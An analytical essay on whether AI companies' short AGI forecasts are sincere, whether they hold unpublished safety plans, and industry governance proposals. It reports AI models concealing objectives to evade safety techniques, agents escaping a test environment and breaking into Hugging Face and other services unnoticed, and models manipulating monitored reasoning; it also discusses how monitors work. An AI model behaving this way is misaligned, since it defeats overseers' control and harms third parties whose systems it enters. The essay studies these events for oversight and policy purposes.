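No company could comfortably reply that its own forecasts are partly promotional. Anthropic can't tell the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027 and then tell its critics that this was a sales pitch. Only outsiders can use this reply, mainly as a reason to think that a missing safety plan isn't urgent. Whether they are right depends on how much the companies believe their forecasts and how accurate their past forecasts have been.

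### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is better evidence of what a company believes than an essay is. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a listing can sue if the registration statement says something materially false or omits something material. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a statement of opinion can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion, but not merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong.

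The public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) quoted the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

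These warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Companies face legal penalties for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one, so their lawyers include nearly everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, runs to 50,400.

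Anthropic's statements about the present are more informative, because a company can't add those just to be safe. It told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It said the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how aligned they are. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

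The prospectus also counts against the idea that Anthropic sells shares by frightening people, because a company doing that would probably emphasize existential risk when offering shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

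Anthropic's own statements give more support to the suspicion that it sells shares by promising rapid progress. Mowshowitz identified the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reported its claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes hopes of curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease. It also quotes Anthropic's admission, which is roughly what the sceptics say, that defending against AI's harms partly conflicts with the "natural incentives" of a for-profit company.

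### Money, targets and people who left

Actions that would ruin a company if its forecast were false are better evidence of what its leaders believe than their words are. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so paying for them would take almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. According to Mills, some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. A company whose leaders privately expected AI to stall would be very foolish to sign such agreements.

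But Anthropic could sign them without expecting powerful AI by 2027. It might just expect many more customers for coding tools and office assistants. The spending is strong evidence that Anthropic believes in rapid growth, but only modest evidence that it believes the dates in its forecasts.

Research decisions are better evidence of whether the companies believe their forecasts. According to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and organized its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability around it. Anthropic postponed its plans for an extremely secure research environment partly because powerful AI might arrive first. Changing a security schedule because of a forecast would be a strange way to seek publicity, especially when the change makes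 the company look less prepared. OpenAI also lost research time when it temporarily paused some training in 2026.

Hobbhahn cited Kokotajlo and Brundage in *What's the short timeline plan?* because former employees have less to gain from promoting a company. Kokotajlo's case is particularly persuasive because he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

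This evidence is limited too. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Some also build careers on forecasting after they leave. By September 2026 people suspected even resignations of being promotional. When a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, shortly before the company was due to publish its prospectus, he felt the need to write that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", as The State of AI reported.

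Taken together, the evidence suggests that executives sincerely expect very rapid progress and choose the more exciting end of their range when they speak in public. This seems much more likely than that the forecasts are only marketing.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Whether executives are sincere matters less to everyone else if their forecasts are accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

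In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published a more aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual rate of progress on each measure with the rate they had predicted, and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised that figure to about 75%.

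| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters on a panel Todd joined | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
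| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

A pace 65% as fast as the scenario's doesn't delay it by much. April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 21 months, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, so events the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen around the end of that year. Those it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but that is still a short timeline.

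Neither set of graders is neutral. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. But they published figures that anyone can check, and some of those figures count against them. The bigger problem is that benchmarks and revenue measure steps towards AGI, and the last steps may be harder. Like most forecasters, Todd also expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect too.

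The sceptics did worst on mathematics, and readers who dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about it as industry promotion would have been badly misled. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy", and Todd had given it a 7% chance of coming true by the end of 2027.

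Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. It's easier to train a model to write good proofs because mathematicians and computers can check them, and nobody can check a business strategy or a safety plan the same way.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026 was the first of the three companies' main dated goals to come due. On 6 September OpenAI reported that it had met the goal "according to our measurements".

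The figure that attracted the most attention was that, in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Until June, the organisation had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI had measured time rather than output, so eight hours an agent spends on something a person could finish in one still count as a full workday. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

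The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI also assessed its own work using a fairly generous definition. It counted a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction as an intern, whereas the intern described in October 2025 was to handle whole packages of work and propose the next experiments. OpenAI's evidence supports the later definition much better than the earlier description.

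Even so, this was a real change. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher used them every day, consuming more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A target that might have been mere publicity in October 2025 was fairly close to how OpenAI worked a year later.

### What has come due

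Most of the executives' forecasts have not reached their deadlines. The clearest exception is Amodei's forecast about programming. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year.

| Statement | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
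|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, then perhaps all of it | September 2025 and March 2026 | Late |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right; heavy use came in 2026 |
| Altman: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Amodei: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No deadline | Nothing to retract |
| Anthropic: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Nearly due |
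| Altman: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not due |
| Anthropic: powerful AI during this Administration | January 2029 | Not due |
| Altman: AGI probably during Trump's term | January 2029 | Not due |
| Amodei: powerful AI almost certainly by 2030 | 2030 | Not due |
| Hassabis: 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | End of the decade | Not due |
| Shah and colleagues: powerful AI plausible by 2030 | No deadline | Nothing to retract |

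Amodei's programming forecast got the direction right but the dates wrong. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is impressive, but it came more than a year after the forecast, and most of the code at a few AI companies is much less than 90% of all code.

Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 is the most interesting one still open. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI meets the company's Nobel Prize standard in one field. Anthropic's definition also requires AI to work alone for days or weeks, which looks further off, since OpenAI's agents often needed help with tasks of a single day. But OpenAI's figures for those tasks ended in July, before it released GPT-6 Astra, so they may be out of date. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached its automated-research threshold, based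 partly on models it had not yet released.

OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, which depends on economically valuable work, is harder to check. The lack of a large effect on employment suggests that no system meeting this definition is in wide use, but it doesn't prove that no company could build one. Hassabis's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2030, because a 50% forecast isn't clearly wrong whether or not the event happens.

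If powerful AI hasn't arrived by spring 2027, Anthropic will have missed the forecast on its website, and sceptics will reasonably say they were right. Under Todd's rule of thumb, though, it could take up to three times as long as executives forecast. Anthropic made its forecast in March 2025, about two years before its latest date, so tripling that period gives March 2031. A company that accepted this later date and needed three years to build a safeguard would still have to start by early 2028.

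## The reply that plans exist but are not public

A company may have started work years ago on the safeguards that take longest to build, without telling anyone. Outsiders who find no dated plan know only that the company hasn't published one. It may have good reasons for keeping a plan private.

For years outsiders had little evidence about whether the companies had secret plans. Yudkowsky was going on an impression when he guessed in 2022 that Anthropic and DeepMind had none. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced the kind of emergency that such a plan would cover, and in September senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote publicly about how ready they were. Their accounts make a complete secret plan unlikely, but partial ones are still possible.

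### What a company has good reason to hide

Secrecy is easiest to justify for security measures. If a published plan showed that a company wouldn't finish setting up monitoring on its research computers until June, a spy would know to act before then. Describing how the monitor works would be worse, because it would help attackers avoid it. The description might also end up in the training data for later models, and a scheming model could learn from it what its overseers look for.

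Safety research can also help competitors. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's concrete progress on alignment had generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. A company that published its plan for the next such technique might show its rivals how to build a better product.

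Pachocki also gave an example of secrecy that served safety. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its model o1-preview from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning to look good. Such training might teach the model to leave its bad intentions out of what it writes. OpenAI also wanted to make the model harder to copy.

If an internal plan estimates a 5% chance that a safeguard will fail disastrously, journalists will quote the figure as soon as they see it, and lawyers will quote it after any accident. Managers who know this may prefer that nobody write the figure down, but omitting it makes the plan worse.

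These dangers apply to some parts of a safety plan much more than to others.

| Part of the plan | Harm from publishing it in full | What the company could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| How a monitor works | Attackers and scheming models learn to avoid it | The share of staged sabotage it must catch, and who checks |
| When a security project will finish | Thieves know how long they have | A rough date, or the AI capability it must precede |
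| Alignment methods under study | Rivals copy them | What the research has to achieve, and by when |
| Estimated chance of failure | Lawsuits and bad press | The highest risk the company would accept |
| Who can stop a model | Very little | Job titles |
| How long the company would delay a model | Embarrassment, and rivals learn how far they could get ahead | Nothing else would do |

Most of these are reasons to leave details out of a published plan rather than withhold the whole plan. Anthropic already omits some details from the public version of its roadmap. The last two rows contain almost nothing that a thief could use.

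### Hobbhahn's order of disclosure

Hobbhahn had asked only for plans "minus secret information". In *What's the short timeline plan?* he also suggested that a company could share its reasoning first with its own staff, then with outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and then with the public.

A company that follows this order benefits even if it stops partway. If an alignment team is counting on much better security by spring, a colleague in security who reads the plan can point out that it won't be ready until autumn. Outside experts can say that both teams are too optimistic, with less fear for their careers than employees would have. Only publication lets the people at risk judge the plan, but the first two steps would catch many of its mistakes.

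The second step would also give the public some indirect evidence. An expert who had read a confidential plan could announce that it existed, had deadlines and seemed realistic, without revealing secrets. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's risk reports, using figures that the company didn't publish. But those reports concern models that Anthropic already has. No outside expert appears to have vouched for a confidential plan for AGI at any of the three companies.

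A company that sincerely wanted to share its plan in confidence would also have little reason to resist auditors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require third-party audits. OpenAI may have had sensible objections to those bills, but an auditor, like a regulator, could read a plan that is too sensitive to publish.

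Some of a company's internal thinking can become public quickly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote a document for his colleagues about why alignment might be very hard, and about a month later posted a public version, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It includes his estimates of how likely several kinds of training were to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic evidently did not think publishing it would help its rivals too much or drive away customers.

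A commenter on an AI safety forum gave a less flattering explanation for what companies don't disclose. Staff have an incentive not to say how much delay their employers would tolerate, because an accurate answer would make the company sound reckless. Safety-minded people outside the companies also avoid the subject, because they don't want to make minimal precautions seem acceptable. The commenter thought that researchers therefore spend too much time on demanding safeguards that companies are unlikely to adopt.

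If this is right, a company may be hiding its plan because the plan is thin. Hobbhahn had to invent a company that would wait three months, because no real company had told him how long it would wait. A company that would wait only two weeks would be embarrassed to publish that, even though the public would have more reason to want to know.

### What outsiders would expect to see

A detailed internal plan would leave signs even if nobody leaked it. Senior safety researchers would say they had a plan they couldn't discuss. In an emergency, the company would follow rules written beforehand, and it could publish them afterwards to show that it had done so. It would also know which safeguards were late, because somebody would be checking.

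If a company had no such plan, its senior researchers would be more likely to admit it, particularly if they were worried. The company would write important rules after accidents instead of before them. It might still respond quickly and sensibly, because capable people often improvise well.

None of these signs is conclusive. A few executives could keep a plan secret from everyone else, but it would be of limited use if the people who had to carry it out couldn't read it. A company with a good plan can also have an accident that the plan didn't cover. The signs are most informative when they come from people who would have to know about a plan, and least when they come from junior staff.

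### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon's resignation, which attracted by far the most attention, is weak evidence about planning. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, and announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

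Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to build such systems first because no rival would be as careful.

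Coxon could easily have been unaware of a confidential safety plan, since he was a pretraining researcher who had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

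Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was in a much better position to know. He replied to Coxon on X the next day that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing what it could, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and saw no clear sign that it would get one in time.

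Stanciuc described this as a serving executive's account of his own work. It is an insider's account, but not a company statement. Hubinger's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, written when he was head of Alignment Stress-Testing, warns that his posts don't represent Anthropic's positions. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic does not appear to have answered Hubinger's post publicly since.

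His 10% is a personal estimate too, and a fairly ordinary one among researchers. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, supported Coxon in his own thread, also in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that more senior employees were more concerned.

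That last remark is evidence, though not proof, that there is no reassuring secret plan. If only the most senior people knew the best safety plans, they should be calmer than their juniors. But senior staff may be more worried because they see more powerful models, or because they were already worried and joined early for that reason.

Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, and a company might lack a plan for that and still have a good one for its next few models. His statement makes it very unlikely that Anthropic was hiding a solution, but it doesn't rule out an internal schedule for the stages before superintelligence. Anthropic's roadmap shows that it had at least part of one.

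The reaction to Coxon's and Hubinger's posts also shows why a company might fear candour. Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anthropic still published its prospectus less than seven weeks later. A company that could do that after its head of alignment science gave a 10% chance of human extinction could probably also withstand the reaction to a published list of deadlines.

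### Pachocki on what OpenAI can and cannot do

Pachocki published his essay two days before Coxon resigned. It carries more weight as a company statement than posts on X do, because OpenAI put it on its own website under its chief scientist's name. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the essay came out on the same day OpenAI reported its progress on automating research.

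Pachocki wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected AI progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He was concerned that "no one is prepared" for the consequences. The public can't see those results, so he was asking readers to take the forecast partly on trust. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he did not ask readers to trust that OpenAI had an unpublished answer.

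He described two main ways of training a model to behave well, and a weakness in each.

In one approach, developers reward a model during training for following a written set of principles. This works well in ordinary situations, but the model may not apply the principles to situations that training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned.

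The other approach is to train a model on plenty of text that shows good behaviour and let it generalise. Further training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever completes the task.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, which it tries not to reward or punish during training. Pachocki called this OpenAI's primary bet and disclosed that it was becoming less dependable, for several reasons:

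- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can't leave the reasoning entirely alone.
- They are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do more without writing anything down.

OpenAI is trying to fix this. Pachocki hoped to combine reading a model's reasoning with directly monitoring activity inside its network. He also wrote that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had chosen not to focus on improving its models' mathematics because it considered automated research, including alignment research, more urgent. It also planned to use its strongest models to secure important computer systems before other people's AI attacked them.

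This is a fairly full description of what OpenAI is working on, and much of it would belong in a safety plan. Hobbhahn had asked companies to say quickly if their models' reasoning became unreadable, and Pachocki's warning partly met this request. But he set no deadline for the new monitors to work and no level of reliability they had to reach. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but did not say what would count as a need. He hoped that slowdowns would become common until the whole industry had shared safety standards.

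OpenAI's secrecy may have made Pachocki's job harder, since there would have been less to misread if the company had explained the changes to its models before news of them leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in his own *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, thought that Pachocki was partly rushing to correct misunderstandings after the leak, and feared that rivals who misread it might care less about keeping their own models' reasoning readable.

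### OpenAI's summer as a test of preparedness

OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment in July and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that several models had coordinated the escape and that their developers had not noticed. A company that expects to build an automated researcher by March 2028 should have a plan for such escapes, because that system would do its work on the company's own computers.

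Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reported that once OpenAI knew, it immediately suspended the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever the models might run code. The company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

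The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI will also absorb the cost of a new monitoring system, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for the riskiest work. For comparison, Hobbhahn had suggested that developers accept up to double the cost in ordinary uses, and five times the cost in high-stakes ones, to keep their models' reasoning readable.

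Some of this is consistent with a prior plan. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already provided for pausing development. Suspending anything that could run code is also a sensible first step in an emergency plan, but a competent team could have thought of it that afternoon without one.

The evidence that no detailed plan existed is stronger. OpenAI announced the new monitoring, and new protocols for keeping control of models during training, only after the break-in. The danger was already known eighteen months earlier, when Hobbhahn wrote that every AI company should have a full team building monitors, and that the most sensitive monitors should cover agents working inside the company before ordinary chatbots. If an internal plan had been as careful as his "low-effort post", that monitoring would have been running by July 2026, or the plan would at least have shown that it was late.

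OpenAI also lacked a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted one. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he said, adding that OpenAI was not alone. If OpenAI had a detailed confidential emergency plan, it lacked one of the simplest parts to write, since a reporting policy requires no progress in alignment.

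The response therefore looks like a general commitment to pause, followed by competent improvisation. OpenAI could change this impression by publishing any procedure it had written before July, with technical details removed.

It is also hard to tell how much the pause slowed OpenAI down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. However, most of the computing power freed by its later, further restrictions went to other models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Nolan, it also told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after the report that its largest runs were on hold. Either this was one of those runs and the hold ended soon after the report, or it was a different run and the hold was narrower than it sounded. Outsiders could have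 worked out which if OpenAI had published a rule for ending a pause.

Anthropic's behaviour that summer was even harder to follow from outside. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Anthropic was therefore probably holding back some training at about the time it made the August statement, though it may have seen the pause as a repair and not a slowdown. Either way, outsiders in August would have thought it less cautious than it was, so secrecy can also hide good conduct.

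### No solution, and no plan for not having one

The statement "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" could mean that Anthropic has no method it expects to work, or that it has no plan for finding one. A company might also have no plan for what to do if its search fails. Doctors may have no cure for a disease while running a well-organised search for one, and they still need to decide how to treat patients in the meantime.

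Hubinger's earlier essay makes the first meaning much more likely. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but researchers had not yet reached the hard parts of the problem. People can still check what today's models do, and today's misaligned models are bad at hiding it. He worried most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it could reward them for gaining money and power. In early 2024 he had given this a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic.

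The essay then sets out nine lines of research, including making models report their own intentions honestly and building deliberately misaligned models to practise on. Hubinger thought it was "a very good plan" to get as far as possible and then have AI do the remaining alignment research. He warned against relying on this alone, because people would first have to align the AI doing the research, and a company in a race might run out of time if it left everything to the end. So Anthropic does have a research plan, but it has no deadlines.

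| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A method known to align superintelligence | None, according to Hubinger | None, according to Pachocki |
| A plan to find one | Nine lines of research, with AI doing more of the work over time | Build an automated researcher and work on alignment with it |
| A plan for failing to find one | Overlapping checks and controls on misaligned models | Withhold further scaling "as needed" |

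It would be unfair to blame either company for the first row, since no one else has solved the problem. The second row is respectable, but it has no date.

The third matters most if the companies' forecasts are right, because a company that expects superintelligence within a few years may have to decide what to do without a solution to alignment. In "Putting up Bumpers", a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Bowman wrote that researchers were unlikely to solve alignment adequately in time, and even less likely to know that they had. He thought they could still "muddle through" by catching and correcting problems. Hubinger likewise saw controls on a misaligned model as a second layer of defence that could gain time for more research.

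These are ways of continuing without a solution. Neither specifies how much evidence of danger would make the company stop, or for how long. Companies have the least reason to keep this part of a plan secret, because a commitment such as "we will stop for six months if our monitors miss more than 1% of staged sabotage" contains nothing a thief could use, although a rival could learn from it how long it would have to get ahead.

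## The reply that no company can plan alone

In 2026 leaders of all three companies answered their critics by arguing that if one company slows down alone, a less careful one will take its place. An adequate safety plan, they said, therefore has to bind every leading developer and have government backing.

No company can arrange a long, industry-wide pause by itself. But a company can still decide what it will do if its rivals refuse to join, and that is when the public most needs a plan.

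### What Hobbhahn's plan left out

A friendlier version of this argument appeared in the comments under Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* Hobbhahn had assumed no major treaty or law. A commenter named Akash thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that it left technical work to do almost everything. Akash suggested that a plan centred on governments would include very different measures:

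- Show officials what dangerous AI can do.
- Find the people best suited to explaining misalignment to senior policymakers, and have them practise.
- Decide what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead, such as joining it or making a costly joint push for government action.
- Help governments notice emergencies and respond to them.
- Draft proposals for a national or international AI project, and ways to verify AI agreements, before governments ask for them.

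Akash thought the US government might change its mind quickly, as it had after the attacks of September 11, 2001. ChatGPT had also drawn the government into AI policy when few people expected that. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write out this plan in detail.

Akash wanted a government plan in addition to the companies' own, but in their later argument the executives tend to treat the governments' plan as the one that matters.

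### What slowing down alone would achieve

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off cooperating but each does better individually by refusing. In a hypothetical case, two equally advanced companies would have time to build better safeguards if both slowed down.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Who leads afterwards |
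|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 10% | Either company |
| Only one slows down | 9% | The company that kept going |
| Both slow down | 4% | Either company |

A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and reduces the risk by only one percentage point, because its rival builds much the same system anyway. If both slow down, the risk falls by six points and neither falls behind. Slowing down alone could increase the risk if the rival is much more reckless. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, raised this concern about letting "the least cautious actors catch up". Anthropic accepted that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company was ahead.

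The example assumes that the companies are equally advanced. A company with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, and some delays are short enough for any company to accept. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training without an agreement with its rivals. So the prisoner's dilemma is a much better explanation for why no company would stop for two years on its own than for why none has published how long it would stop.

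### What the three chief executives proposed

Hassabis had been making part of this argument since February 2025, when he said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In the summer of 2026 he, Altman and Amodei each published a proposal for governing the most advanced models.

On 2 June, OpenAI argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Amodei published his *Policy on the AI Exponential* eight days later. Altman's proposal appeared in the Financial Times on 1 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes its main passages. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry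 Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

| Proposal | Who would assess models | Power over a release | Role in slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government | None | CAISI would inform decisions about pace |
| Amodei | A government agency or private testers it authorises | Government could block or reverse it | Possible tougher rules later, not specified |
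| Altman | A US-led international forum | Those who follow the rules get access to the technology | Guard against "unsafe racing" |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | None at first; later, models would have to pass | Could coordinate a slowdown |

The main disagreement is over who can block a model's release. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

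Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's, and noted that most of what OpenAI's system would need to work did not exist yet.

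Hassabis proposed a gentler start, with companies voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release. The tests would become compulsory for the American market once they had proved reliable. Altman's forum had the widest reach, but SiliconANGLE considered enforcement the open question, because inspectors can't examine a model in training the way they examine a nuclear plant.

Critics worried that these proposals would favor the companies making them. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle certification, while start-ups don't. Hassabis and Amodei tried to limit this advantage by applying their proposed rules only to the most powerful models.

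A bigger problem for the mismatch argument is that most of these checks happen around a model's release, which could be too late for an automated researcher working inside the company. OpenAI partly addressed this by proposing regular outside assessments of internal use, but the assessors would only report their findings. Hassabis came closest to addressing it by letting his standards body coordinate a slowdown in development "if deemed necessary", but he did not explain who would decide whether it was necessary.

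The proposals also have to take effect in time. Amodei thought governments' early steps were already "at least a year out of step" with AI, and that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the years Congress might take to pass a law. Hassabis hoped to have his standards body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If their forecasts are right, a company that waits for legislation could easily build AGI before the law exists.

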